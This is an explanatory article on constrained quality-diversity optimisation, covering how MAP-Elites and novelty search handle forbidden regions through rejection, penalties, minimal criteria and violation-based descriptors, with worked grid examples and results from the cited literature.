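# Constrained quality-diversity search and forbidden regions of the search space

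## What is a quality-diversity archive, and how can part of it be forbidden?

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return a collection of different kinds of solution, each good of its kind, instead of a single best one. If the task is to design a fast walking robot, an ordinary optimiser returns the fastest design it can find. A quality-diversity algorithm returns the fastest design it can find for each combination of height and weight that interests the user, such as tall and heavy or short and light. The methods come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that improves candidate solutions by repeated random variation and selection. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, put the typical size of such a collection at a few thousand solutions, from which an engineer then picks by criteria that are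 hard to write into a formula, such as looks or ease of manufacture.

For each candidate solution x, a score f(x) measures how good it is, and a descriptor b(x) lists the measured features that decide what kind it is. The task is to find, for every descriptor value b, the x with the highest f(x) among those with b(x) = b. Descriptors usually vary continuously (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*), so the exact task contains infinitely many subproblems. Many algorithms therefore divide the descriptor range into a finite number of cells, or niches, and look for the best solution in each. The cells and their contents form the archive, and the solution a cell currently holds is its elite.

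Solving all these subproblems at once has an advantage over solving them one by one, because a solution that fails at one subproblem may help with another. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues give the example of a six-legged robot that has to learn to walk in every direction. A search only for ways to walk forward would discard a gait that veers right. A quality-diversity search stores it under "turns right", where it may be the best gait so far, and later variation may turn it into a good gait for some other direction.

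MAP-Elites, the standard quality-diversity algorithm, is used well beyond robotics. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from LORIA, the French laboratory where one of the algorithm's inventors works, lists its use in Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for new mathematical results, and in Meta's search for adversarial prompts against its Llama 3 language model.

### The MAP-Elites loop

MAP-Elites stands for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015) first described it in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. In one experiment, they evolved simulated soft robots inside a cube of 10 by 10 by 10 blocks, each either empty or made of one of four materials. Each robot's score was the distance it covered in ten simulated seconds. The descriptors were the share of the cube that the robot filled and the share of stiff, bone-like material. A grid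 of 128 by 128 cells divided up the possible values of these two descriptors.

1. It generates a number of random solutions, evaluates them and files each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two fall into the same cell, the better one stays.
2. It picks one elite from the archive as a parent, uniformly at random. With 500 filled cells, every elite has a chance of 1 in 500, whatever its score and wherever it sits.
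3. It copies the parent and changes the copy at random. This is variation: usually mutation, sometimes also crossover, which mixes in parts of a second parent.
4. It evaluates the new candidate, often in a simulator, and records the score and the descriptor.
5. It looks up the candidate's cell. If the cell is empty, the candidate moves in. If the cell has an elite, the candidate replaces it only by scoring higher, and otherwise disappears.

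Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. In robotics, this can take several million rounds (Cully and Demiris, 2017, *Quality and Diversity Optimization*).

A filled cell never empties under these rules, and its recorded score never falls. Each candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell, so Mouret and Clune's archives held both quick, flexible two-legged robots that look like rabbits and slow ones with a massive bony back that look like turtles. A search that kept only the single best robot would have discarded the turtle-like ones in favor of the rabbit-like ones.

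However, the algorithm cannot target a particular cell. It changes a robot's description and determines only in step 4 which cell the result belongs in. Some cells stay empty because no solution exists for them (physics may rule out a certain height at a certain weight), others because the search never finds one. The process is better than blind sampling because children tend to resemble their parents. In another of Mouret and Clune's experiments, which evolved small neural networks, most elites descended from a parent nearby in the grid, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. Whole lineages, though, moved long distances and passed through many regions. Closing a cell can therefore lose both the solution it would store and the descendants that solution would have in other cells.

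Researchers often measure a search's success by its coverage, which is the share of cells it has filled, and its QD score, which is the sum of all the elites' scores. The QD score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves the elite in a filled one.

### Novelty search

Novelty search is an older relative of MAP-Elites that does not use a score. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed selecting parents only by how much their behaviour differs from behaviours already found, because a score can mislead. For example, a two-legged robot that falls forward as far as possible scores better on distance than one that wobbles on the spot, but the wobble may be closer to walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling until the robot can only do something new by staying upright.

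The novelty score of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the second nearest and so on. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier solutions that were novel when they were found. The function dist is a domain-specific measure of the difference between two behaviours, and the user sets k by experiment. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 6, the score is 3. A candidate whose score exceeds a fixed threshold enters the archive permanently. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) still uses this formula and threshold to generate artificial optimisation problems.

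MAP-Elites gives difference a modest reward at insertion, where a candidate that reaches an empty cell doesn't have to outperform an existing solution. It gives no preference to parents near empty cells. Novelty search selects parents by how different they are from everything else the search has found, so a sparse region that was favored can become crowded and lose its advantage within a few generations. Mouret and Clune describe populations that rush to such a region, fill it, leave, and later rush back.

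Novelty search with local competition is a hybrid that adds a score back in by comparing each candidate's performance only with that of its nearest neighbours. Cully and Demiris treat the storage of solutions, the selection of parents and the scores that guide selection as separate parts that a designer can recombine. A designer can therefore use novelty to select parents from a grid archive, and findings about plain MAP-Elites under a prohibition may not apply to such a grid.

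### Broken solutions and prohibited ones

In constrained optimisation, a candidate is infeasible if it breaks at least one constraint. In practice, the word often means that the candidate does not work. *Persona-driven Dominant/Submissive Map (PDSM) Generation for Tutorials* (2022) evolves maps for a game, and a map is infeasible if the player cannot reach every open tile from the starting point. The program also measures how badly a map fails by the share of open tiles the player can reach, so a map with 45 of its 50 open tiles reachable scores 0.9.

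A prohibited solution, by contrast, works, perhaps very well, but somebody has ruled it out. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, make nearly the same distinction between unrelaxable and relaxable constraints. A candidate must satisfy the unrelaxable constraints for the simulation to produce meaningful output. Relaxable constraints are typically a customer's wishes, such as a budget or a weight limit, and the simulator can evaluate an over-budget design as well as any other.

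A prohibited solution has a meaningful score, possibly the highest in its cell, whereas a broken solution often has none. Unless a rule excludes it, MAP-Elites will store the prohibited solution and breed from it.

Both types can occur in one project. In *Talakat*, Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) evolved levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player has to dodge dense patterns of projectiles. They imposed two constraints. The first caps the number of spawners, the invisible objects that emit bullets, because the level scripts can call themselves and produce millions of spawners in a fraction of a second. Such a level is broken, and their first attempt, with plain MAP-Elites, failed because of this problem. The second constraint requires at least ten bullets on the screen in more than half of all frames. A level that violates it runs well but isn't the sort the designers wanted. Without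 this constraint, a level with a nearly empty screen would probably have scored rather high, because the score for permitted levels grows with the time that an automatic player survives. They call both kinds of level infeasible and put them in the same population.

Le Digabel and Wild call a constraint relaxable if only the solution that the search finally proposes has to satisfy it, so the search may violate it along the way. This is fine for a budget, because a design that exceeds the budget does no harm while it is only stored on a disk. It is not enough for a prohibition on producing something at all, because the search may have produced the forbidden thing even if the final archive doesn't contain it.

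### Whole cells and cuts across cells

The forbidden region is the part of the search space whose solutions are unwanted, however well they would score. How this region maps onto the grid depends on the descriptors.

In the simplest case, the forbidden region is a set of whole cells. Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, built archives that allow this by using constraint violations as descriptors. Each constraint has five bins, from no violation to a violation greater than 1. With two inequality constraints, the grid has 25 cells, and all the feasible solutions fall in one corner cell. Fioravanzo and Iacca kept the other 24 open to see how much a designer could gain by relaxing a constraint. Forbidding those cells would require only a list of their numbers.

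More often, no descriptor measures the property that the rule restricts. Khalifa and colleagues sorted their levels by how much input a level demands of the player, how close the bullets come and how much of the screen they occupy. None of these descriptors counts spawners, so any cell can hold levels with too many spawners as well as levels that are allowed. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026), a recent example, arranges movable objects in a robot's workspace. Its archive is a 20 by 20 grid, with the mean distance between objects on one axis and the offset of their common centre on the other. No two objects may be closer than 0.12 metres. Three objects at distances of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30 metres from one another have a mean distance of 0.30, and so do three at 0.05, 0.42 and 0.43. If the centres also match, both arrangements belong in the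 same cell, even though only the second breaks the rule.

A list of closed cells cannot exclude such a region. The algorithm has to test every candidate, because otherwise a forbidden solution with a high score can replace a permitted one in an open cell. If the forbidden property is measurable, a designer can try to avoid this problem by adding it to the descriptors. But ten bins for a new property turn a grid of 100 cells into one of 1,000, and Lin and colleagues identify this exponential growth as the basic limitation of fixed grids. Even with the new descriptor, the boundary of the forbidden region can still run through the middle of a cell.

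Even when nothing is forbidden, descriptors chosen in advance can misrepresent complex solutions or filter out behaviour that nobody foresaw, as Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025) warn in *Vector Quantized-Elites*. They let a neural network learn the cells instead. That may suit exploration, but it makes a prohibition harder to state because the cells no longer correspond to anything a person has named.

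### Five points at which a rule can act

A prohibition can enter the loop at proposal, evaluation, insertion, parent selection or, where the algorithm uses it, the novelty calculation.

A rule applied at proposal either keeps variation from producing forbidden candidates or discards them before anything else happens. For this, the algorithm must recognise a forbidden candidate from its description alone. Le Digabel and Wild call a constraint "a priori" if a program can check it without running the simulation, and "simulation-based" otherwise. A minimum distance between objects is a priori because the candidate is just a list of positions and angles, while a rule about how a robot moves is simulation-based. Rules that close cells are usually simulation-based too, because the descriptor that assigns a candidate to its cell often comes from the evaluation.

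A rule applied at evaluation changes the score of any candidate that violates it. The algorithm runs the candidate as usual, then subtracts a penalty from its score or assigns it the lowest possible value.

A rule applied at insertion keeps forbidden candidates out of the archive without changing their scores. This is the easiest rule to add to MAP-Elites, but its effect is easy to overrate. In the pseudocode by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the routine for adding a solution to the archive begins by evaluating it, so the search has already generated and evaluated a forbidden candidate by the time the rule applies. The candidate's parent is still in the archive and may produce another like it in the next round. An archive can therefore contain no forbidden solutions even when the crossing rate, the share of all new candidates that land in the forbidden region, is high. When the forbidden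 candidates are unplayable levels, the result is wasted computing time.

The algorithm can also apply the rule when it selects parents. It may keep forbidden solutions but never breed from them, or breed less often from permitted solutions whose children tend to break the rule. Plain MAP-Elites does neither, since it chooses parents uniformly. Some variants weight the choice by a "curiosity score", which rises when a parent's child enters the archive and falls when the child is rejected. In those variants, a rule applied at insertion has an unplanned effect on parent selection, because a parent whose children keep landing in closed cells is chosen less often. Mouret and Clune also tried favouring parents next to empty cells, but in preliminary experiments this did no better than uniform choice.

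The designer must also decide whether forbidden solutions count as neighbours when calculating novelty. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021), which evolves spaceship shapes for games, measures a feasible ship's novelty only against other feasible ships.

### A grid with a hole in it

The worry behind all these rules concerns the edge, meaning the permitted solutions or cells from which one ordinary variation step can enter the forbidden region. If a search that favors empty cells finds some it can never fill, it might keep trying to fill them. A small example lets us count these attempts.

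In a 10 by 10 grid with columns and rows numbered from 1 to 10, forbidding the 4 by 4 block in columns 4 to 7 and rows 4 to 7 leaves 84 permitted cells. Each child lands one cell up, down, left or right of its parent, with equal probability. A step off the grid leaves the child in its parent's cell. The algorithm picks parents uniformly from the filled cells, as in plain MAP-Elites. It applies the rule at insertion, so it evaluates a child that lands in the block and then discards it. The edge consists of the 16 permitted cells that share a side with the block, four along each side. A cell that touches the block only at a corner, such as the one in column 3 and row 3, is not part of the edge because there are no diagonal steps.

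The example is simpler than a real search because it moves directly from cell to cell. Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites is unnecessary where this is possible, because one could visit every cell in turn. But the example's short steps reasonably represent their finding that most elites have a parent nearby.

Closing the block might draw the search to the block's edge in three ways. The search might choose more of its parents from the 16 cells along the edge, send more of its children into the block, or fill the edge cells with solutions as close to the forbidden side as possible, because the score rises in that direction. The third can happen without the other two. Detecting any of these effects requires a comparison with the same grid when the block is open, since some parents would come from those 16 cells anyway. The grid can show the first two effects but not the third, because a solution's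 position is recorded only by cell.

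## What happens when forbidden candidates are thrown away?

The simplest way to enforce a prohibition is to discard every candidate that violates it. Researchers call this the death penalty, and several older families of algorithms, such as evolution strategies and simulated annealing, routinely use it. Michalewicz points out in *The Significance of the Evaluation Function in Evolutionary Algorithms* that rejecting infeasible candidates removes the need to score them, repair them or compare them with feasible ones. The designer only has to supply a test for whether a candidate is feasible.

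### Closed cells

Under the death penalty, a candidate enters a MAP-Elites archive only if it is permitted and satisfies the usual insertion rule. A cell that lies wholly inside the forbidden region can therefore never be filled. A cell that the boundary cuts through can still be filled, but its elite may be worse than the best forbidden solution in that cell.

Some designers give forbidden candidates the lowest possible score instead of discarding them. In an ordinary evolving population this has nearly the same effect, because the worst members soon die out. But an archive stores the first candidate to reach an empty cell, whatever its score, so the algorithm can pick a forbidden candidate as a parent even if it scored minus one million. If the whole cell is forbidden, no permitted candidate can ever replace the forbidden one. An archive therefore has to reject forbidden candidates outright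 or require a minimum score for entry.

Rejection guarantees that the archive never stores a forbidden solution or breeds from one, provided that the starting solutions pass the same test. The search can still generate forbidden candidates. If all 84 permitted cells are full in the 10 by 10 grid with the 4 by 4 hole, the search picks a parent from the 16 cells along the hole's edge with probability 16/84, and a quarter of the children from those cells land in the hole. The crossing rate is 16/84 × 1/4 = 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, so the search would discard about 48,000 of the next million candidates. The rate doesn't fall with time, because the algorithm doesn't use discarded candidates to adjust its search.

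With the block open and all 100 cells full, 16 percent of children would land in the block, 12 percentage points from parents inside it and 4 from parents outside. Closing the block removes the 12 points and raises the 4 to 4.8, because the search now picks parents from 84 cells instead of 100. In this example, discarding forbidden candidates therefore produces 70 percent fewer of them, entirely because forbidden solutions never become parents.

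### Minimal criteria novelty search

Novelty search has no cells to close and no performance score to lower. In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley therefore applied the death penalty to novelty itself. A solution that meets a minimal criterion keeps its usual novelty score ρ(x), and a solution that fails gets zero:

ρ′(x) = ρ(x) if x meets the criterion, and 0 if it does not

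A robot that fails the criterion now ranks below every robot that passes, however novel its behaviour, and passing by a wide margin brings no further advantage. Lehman and Stanley's reasons were partly biological. Every successful organism meets the same minimal demand, to survive and reproduce, and they describe natural evolution as a process that keeps finding new ways to meet it.

In two maze navigation experiments, minimal criteria novelty search evolved successful navigators more consistently than either ordinary novelty search or a conventional search that rewards progress on the task.

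The layout of the mazes helps to explain why. According to *Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2015), the mazes were open, with no exterior walls. A robot in a closed maze can end up somewhere new only by getting further along the corridors, but in an open maze it can leave, and the space outside offers endless new places to stop, each of which earns a high novelty score. Ordinary novelty search therefore explored the outside, away from the exit. A criterion such as staying inside the maze gives every robot that leaves a score of zero, so selection acts only on what robots do in the corridors.

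Pruning helped in the maze experiment because wandering outside the maze brought the robots no nearer to the exit, so the search lost little by excluding that region. A prohibition may instead close off a region with many good solutions and useful ancestors, and we can infer little about that case from the maze result.

If every solution in the population fails the criterion, every novelty score is zero and selection has no basis for preferring one parent to another. A candidate that nearly passes scores the same as one that fails badly, so the search is random until a candidate passes by chance. Lehman and Stanley therefore advise seeding the starting population with a solution known to pass.

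Another remedy is to start with a lenient criterion and tighten it. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014), in *PMCNS*, did this with a minimum performance score that rose during the run. On two swarm-robotics tasks, their method outperformed both pure novelty search and search by performance alone. But it needs a criterion that can be tightened gradually, and it accepts candidates early in the run that it would reject later, so it doesn't suit cases where forbidden candidates must never be produced.

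### How strict should the criterion be?

Later work selected candidates by the criterion alone, with no novelty score. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, mazes and the agents that navigate them evolve together, each group under its own criterion. A single run produced a broad range of both mazes and routes.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, measured how much the strictness of the requirement for reproducing matters. In their simulated world, Chromaria, creatures have bodies made of coloured pixels and are steered by neural networks. To meet the minimal criterion for reproducing, a creature must travel to a spot where the colours on the ground resemble its own and plant itself there. Every creature that succeeds has offspring, however well it does otherwise. In some of the runs, Soros and colleagues removed the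 criterion and let every creature reproduce. All 50 runs began with the same ancestor and lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days per run. To measure diversity, they sorted body colours into 216 bins and counted how many the breeding population had filled by the end.

| Required colour match | Runs | Average bins filled, of 216 | Course of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Hardly any change |
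| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady change in bodies and behaviour |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Widest range of behaviours |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | Chaos at first, then stagnation |

Under the strict criterion, evolution barely left the magenta and blue of the ancestor, even though the success rate for planting rose steadily and roughly doubled over the runs with a criterion. Many creatures can pass a strict criterion if they closely resemble those that passed before them. Similarly, a low rate of crossing into a forbidden region may mean that a search explores widely while avoiding that region, or that it hardly moves.

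Without a criterion, the creatures filled every colour bin but eventually stopped trying to plant, and crashing into walls became common. Counting filled bins would not have revealed this decline. MAP-Elites is partly protected against it because a candidate must outscore the occupant of a filled cell to replace it.

Chromaria also differs from a grid with closed cells because a planted creature becomes part of the ground and creates new places where others can plant. A strict criterion therefore slows the growth of the permitted space as well as the search within it, whereas a fixed prohibition does not change that space. So the number of bins lost at 95 percent is a poor guide to how many cells an archive would lose.

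### Islands of permitted space

In several papers from the mid-1990s, Michalewicz argued against discarding infeasible candidates, a method known as the death penalty. One of them, *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* (1995), cites an earlier argument by Richardson and colleagues that genetic algorithms work by combining partial information from the whole population, so infeasible members should contribute theirs too. For example, if a robot design has an unusually good leg but exceeds its budget because of an expensive motor, the death penalty discards the leg along with the motor.

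Michalewicz adds that the easiest route to the best permitted solution may cross a forbidden region. If all of column 5 in the grid is closed instead of the hole, 40 permitted cells remain on the left and 50 on the right. A search that starts on the left and moves one cell at a time will never fill any of the 50 cells on the right, even though they are permitted. If column 5 were open, its elites would become the parents of solutions in column 6. Liapis and colleagues describe this danger for minimal criteria novelty search, which may get trapped in a small, isolated region of feasible space.

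Lehman and Stanley's advice about seeding can make stranding more likely. Starting from one permitted solution keeps the search from being random, but it also determines which island the search will explore. Seeds on both sides of column 5 would solve the problem, if the designer knows that the column separates two permitted regions. Mutations large enough to jump over the column would also help.

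Michalewicz (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints*, compared the death penalty with five other methods on five numerical problems. Permitted solutions made up at most 0.51 percent of the search space in these problems, and about three in a million in one of them. When the search started from a random population, the death penalty produced meaningful results only on the problem with the highest share of permitted solutions.

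Michalewicz then gave the death penalty method, which discards forbidden candidates, a feasible starting population and still judged its performance quite poor. On one problem, where the best permitted value is 7,049 and lower is better, its median result over ten runs was 8,559. Two methods that tolerated some violations during the search reached medians of 8,206 and 8,271, but the other three, all based on penalties, settled on solutions that typically broke three constraints. On the problem where about three in a million random points are permitted, the death penalty's median was 27.1, against an optimum of 24.3. Only one method achieved a better median without breaking any constraints, at 26.9. The results support the advice to start from a feasible solution more clearly than they support a general rule against discarding.

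These were also searches for a single best solution in spaces that were almost entirely infeasible. Michalewicz accepts that rejection can work reasonably well when the permitted region is a sizeable part of the space and is convex (a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it). Liapis and colleagues likewise note that the death penalty may do little damage when infeasible candidates are rare. In their tests on game levels, minimal criteria novelty search explored large permitted spaces efficiently.

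When forbidden candidates are rare, losing material by discarding them is less of a concern, but discarding them can still cause stranding. The closed column takes up only 10 percent of the grid but cuts it in two, while the square hole takes up 16 percent and strands nothing because a lineage can go around it. A designer therefore needs to know the shape of the forbidden region as well as its size to judge whether discarding is safe.

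### Hard constraints in recent work

Recent quality-diversity projects don't always discard forbidden candidates, even when they easily could. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, every layout of objects on the robot's table is supposed to respect the 12-centimetre clearance and keep each object at least 15 centimetres from the end of the robot's arm. The implementation could reject layouts that break these rules before any simulation, but instead it evaluates them and adds a penalty to the objective.

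The death penalty might be unattractive here because, by a rough calculation, it would discard most early candidates in the hardest scene, including many in which seven of the eight objects were well placed. The usable area measures 55 by 90 centimetres, and two objects placed on it at random will be too close together about 8 percent of the time. Eight objects form 28 pairs. If each pair independently had an 8 percent chance of being too close, about 90 percent of random layouts would contain at least one violation.

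The archives in this project ended up between 93.5 and 100 percent full, but some of the stored layouts may break the rules, because a penalised layout can still enter an empty cell unless the archive sets a minimum score. Guaranteeing that every stored layout obeys the rules would require checking the finished archive or rejecting violations at insertion.

A constraint can also be built into the simulated system, so that no candidate can break it. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis tested a robotic arm with limited movement in some joints, as might happen after a motor fault. The arm cannot exceed those limits whatever commands a candidate contains, so the crossing rate is zero. The difficulty is then in designing the grid. Their method, which learns its cells from the solutions it finds, outperformed MAP-Elites with a hand-made grid. They had expected this, because a designer needs to know the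 constraints in advance to draw a suitable grid by hand.

A grid drawn without that knowledge may include cells that no allowed solution can reach, which lowers the coverage of even a perfect search. In the 10 by 10 grid with the hole, a perfect search fills only 84 percent of the cells.

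## What does a penalty do inside an archive?

Instead of discarding a forbidden candidate, an algorithm can subtract a penalty from its score and let it compete. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, write the penalised score as

W(x) = Z(x) − P(x)

Here Z(x) is the ordinary score, which earlier formulas called f(x), and P(x) is the total penalty for the rules that x breaks. A permitted solution has P(x) = 0. Coello Coello (2002) describes penalties as the oldest way to add constraints to an algorithm built without them, and Liapis and colleagues call penalties the most popular way in genetic optimisation.

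A constant penalty subtracts the same amount from every forbidden candidate's score. A graded penalty grows with the violation, usually in proportion to its size or the square of its size. An adaptive penalty changes during the run based on the search's progress.

### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose the score of a solution is x, a number between 0 and 1, and every x above 0.6 is forbidden. The best permitted solution is then x = 0.6. The table gives the x with the highest penalised score under each of several penalties, all of which apply only above 0.6.

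| Penalty P(x) | Best x | W at that x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5(x − 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2(x − 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5(x − 0.6)² | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 50(x − 0.6)² | 0.61 | 0.605 |

A linear penalty works only if it grows faster than the score. Each extra unit of x adds 1 to the score, so a penalty of 0.5 per unit leaves the optimum at x = 1, while a penalty of 2 per unit moves it to the boundary.

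A quadratic penalty moves the maximum of W toward the boundary but always leaves it in the forbidden region. With P(x) = c(x − 0.6)², the slope of W is 1 − 2c(x − 0.6), which reaches zero at x = 0.6 + 1/(2c). This is 0.7 for c = 5 and 0.61 for c = 50. The penalty is almost flat near the boundary, so a small violation incurs almost no penalty while the score keeps rising at the full rate.

The constant penalty of 0.5 has a different weakness. It makes x = 0.6 the best solution overall, but W still rises beyond the boundary, from 0.1 just above x = 0.6 to 0.5 at x = 1. So a search that starts at x = 0.8 and takes small steps will go deeper into the forbidden region. Under the linear penalty of 2(x − 0.6), W falls as x increases from 0.6 to 1, so the same search would move back toward the boundary.

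These sizes are easy to choose because we know how fast the score rises beyond the boundary. A designer usually doesn't know this, and Kimbrough and colleagues know of no way to calculate the right penalty from first principles. A very high penalty in effect discards forbidden candidates, while a very low one fills the population with forbidden candidates that score well. They also object that W combines a solution's quality with how badly it breaks the rules, which weakens selection for obeying the rules. Their own method scores infeasible solutions separately.

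### Forbidden cells fill anyway

In an ordinary population, a solution with a low W has few offspring and soon disappears. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) still describes standard MAP-Elites as selecting parents uniformly and letting any solution enter an empty cell. In that algorithm, W therefore matters only when a new solution competes with a cell's current elite.

If we divide the range of x into ten cells of width 0.1, the top four cells lie wholly in the forbidden region, so the penalty affects only which forbidden solution each one holds. A constant penalty doesn't affect even that, because it lowers the fitness of every competing solution by the same amount. With the penalty 2(x − 0.6), the cell between 0.8 and 0.9 ends up with a solution near 0.8 instead of one near 0.9. The violation shrinks by at most 0.1, and once the archive is full, four in ten parents are still forbidden.

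The same is true of the 10 by 10 grid with the 4 by 4 block. If the algorithm penalises the block without closing it, the crossing rate settles at 16 percent, as if there were no rule. Likewise, if a prohibited topic had its own cells in an archive of research ideas sorted by topic, the penalty would lower the scores of ideas on that topic without excluding any of them.

### Where a penalty does work

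A penalty can remove forbidden solutions from cells that permitted solutions can also reach. Suppose each solution in the example also has a colour, any colour can go with any x, and the archive sorts solutions by colour. The comparison in the table then applies within each cell. With the penalty 2(x − 0.6), every cell's elite moves towards 0.6. With 5(x − 0.6)², every elite moves towards 0.7, so a full archive might consist entirely of forbidden solutions.

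An adaptive penalty requires extra bookkeeping. Under 5(x − 0.6)², a solution at 0.7 enters the archive with a score of 0.65. If the factor later rises from 5 to 50, its score should fall to 0.2. Unless the algorithm recalculates stored scores, the solution keeps its old score of 0.65, and a permitted solution at 0.6 cannot replace it. Recalculation takes little computation if the archive stores Z and the size of the violation separately.

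The robot-workspace archive in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* has cells that can hold either a permitted or a penalised layout, so a permitted layout can easily replace a penalised one that filled the cell first.

A penalty also has more effect if the choice of parents depends on the score. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note that choosing parents uniformly works surprisingly well but that other rules can make the search converge faster. Suppose the algorithm draws two elites at random from the full 10 by 10 grid and breeds from the better one. If the penalty puts all 16 forbidden elites below all the permitted ones, a forbidden elite becomes a parent only when both draws are forbidden, which happens 2.6 percent of the time. If scores are otherwise unrelated to position, the crossing rate drops from 16 percent to about 6.6 percent, not far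 above the 4.8 percent for outright rejection.

The robot-workspace project used CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites in which the score guides the search more directly. Three samplers, called emitters, each draw 30 layouts at a time from a probability distribution and shift the distribution towards the layouts that rank highest. According to *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), which proposes a successor to CMA-ME, candidates that reach an empty cell are ranked by their score, and those that reach a filled cell are ranked by how much they improve on the occupant. The penalty therefore steers an emitter away from forbidden layouts when the emitter is filling empty cells.

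The same ranking can backfire in filled cells. Suppose a wholly forbidden cell holds a solution with a penalised score of −100, and a milder violator scoring −40 replaces it. The improvement is 60, whereas a permitted solution that raises its cell's score from 2 to 3 gives an improvement of 1. The emitter would rank the forbidden solution higher, and a harsher graded penalty would make the difference larger.

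The successor algorithm, CMA-MAE, gives every cell, even an empty one, an acceptance threshold that a candidate must exceed to enter. The threshold starts at a minimum score that the user chooses. If the minimum is 0 and the penalty is a constant 1, the penalty acts as a death penalty, because x − 1 is never above 0 and so no forbidden x in the example can enter.

The threshold separates permitted from forbidden solutions less cleanly when the penalty is graded. Under 2(x − 0.6), W never falls below 0.2, so a minimum of 0 excludes nothing. A minimum of 0.5 excludes everything from 0.7 upwards, but it also excludes the permitted solutions up to 0.5 and still admits the forbidden ones between 0.6 and 0.7. A designer also can't always use zero as the minimum. In the robot project's hardest scene, which had eight objects to choose from, it would have excluded every layout the search found, since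 the best scored −0.99.

Testing for feasibility before comparing scores avoids these difficulties. *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems* (Brevault and Balesdent, 2023) adapts MAP-Elites in this way for aerospace design, including an aircraft wing and a two-stage sounding rocket. The algorithm first checks whether a candidate satisfies the constraints, and only then whether its cell is empty or its score beats the elite's. Since each simulation takes minutes, the inner search uses statistical predictions of the constraints and admits a candidate only if its expected violation is below a set limit. The exact simulation later checks some of these candidates, and only those that pass enter the final archive. The size of the expected violation affects which candidates the inner search admits, as it would with a graded penalty, but the score still measures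 only performance.

### Penalising novelty

Liapis and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a penalty should change in novelty search. If solution i is forbidden, the penalty could lower its novelty score ρ(i). If i is permitted and its neighbour j is forbidden, the penalty could instead change the distance d(i, j) between them.

A forbidden solution can be penalised by lowering its novelty score, ρ(i). Minimal criteria novelty search sets the score to zero. A smaller, fixed penalty tends to have a stronger effect as the archive fills up, because novelty scores tend to fall. A penalty of 2 is mild when typical solutions score 10 and prohibitive when they score 1. However low its own score is, the forbidden solution also remains a neighbour of permitted ones and makes them look less novel.

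If the penalty changes the distance, the designer has to decide whether to reduce or increase it. In the earlier example, a solution with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 6 had a novelty of 3. Suppose the solution is permitted but its nearest neighbour is forbidden. Reducing that neighbour's distance to 0 lowers the novelty to 2.67, which penalises a permitted solution for being near a forbidden one. Ignoring the forbidden neighbour and counting the next permitted one, say at distance 7, raises the novelty to 5, which rewards the solution for its position. Liapis and colleagues prefer to avoid such comparisons by keeping permitted and forbidden solutions in separate populations.

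### Violation as an axis of the map

Fioravanzo and Iacca built archives that need no penalty because they use constraint violations as descriptors. A solution that slightly exceeds a limit goes in a different cell from one that satisfies it, so the two never compete. Each constraint has five bins, for violations of exactly zero, up to 0.0001, up to 0.01, up to 1, and above 1.

They tested the idea on 18 standard problems from a 2010 competition, each with up to four constraints, in versions with 10 and 30 variables. They ran every version 25 times, with 200,000 evaluations per run for 10 variables and 600,000 for 30, and picked parents uniformly.

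With 10 variables, small mutations and no crossover, the search found a permitted solution in all 25 runs on five problems, in some runs on another five, and in none on the remaining eight. The five problems on which every run succeeded had only inequality constraints, which set a limit that a quantity must not exceed. Equality constraints, which require a quantity to equal an exact value, were much harder. The search never found a permitted solution for seven of the 12 problems with an equality constraint.

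The best algorithm on this benchmark, εDEag, found permitted solutions in every run on nearly all the problems. Its solutions were also several orders of magnitude better than those of MAP-Elites on the problems that MAP-Elites always solved, except for one 10-variable problem where MAP-Elites with crossover found a better solution.

Fioravanzo and Iacca suspect that MAP-Elites spent too many evaluations among infeasible solutions, as earlier researchers had found for methods that treat constraint violations as extra objectives. The size of the grid makes this plausible. Each constraint has five bins, so a problem with two inequality and two equality constraints has 5⁴ = 625 cells. One bin is feasible for each inequality constraint and two for each equality constraint, where the benchmark tolerates an error of 0.0001. Feasible solutions can therefore occupy only four cells, and if the grid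 were full, only 0.64 percent of parents would be feasible. On one problem with the same number of constraints of each type, the search found a feasible solution in 4 of 25 runs.

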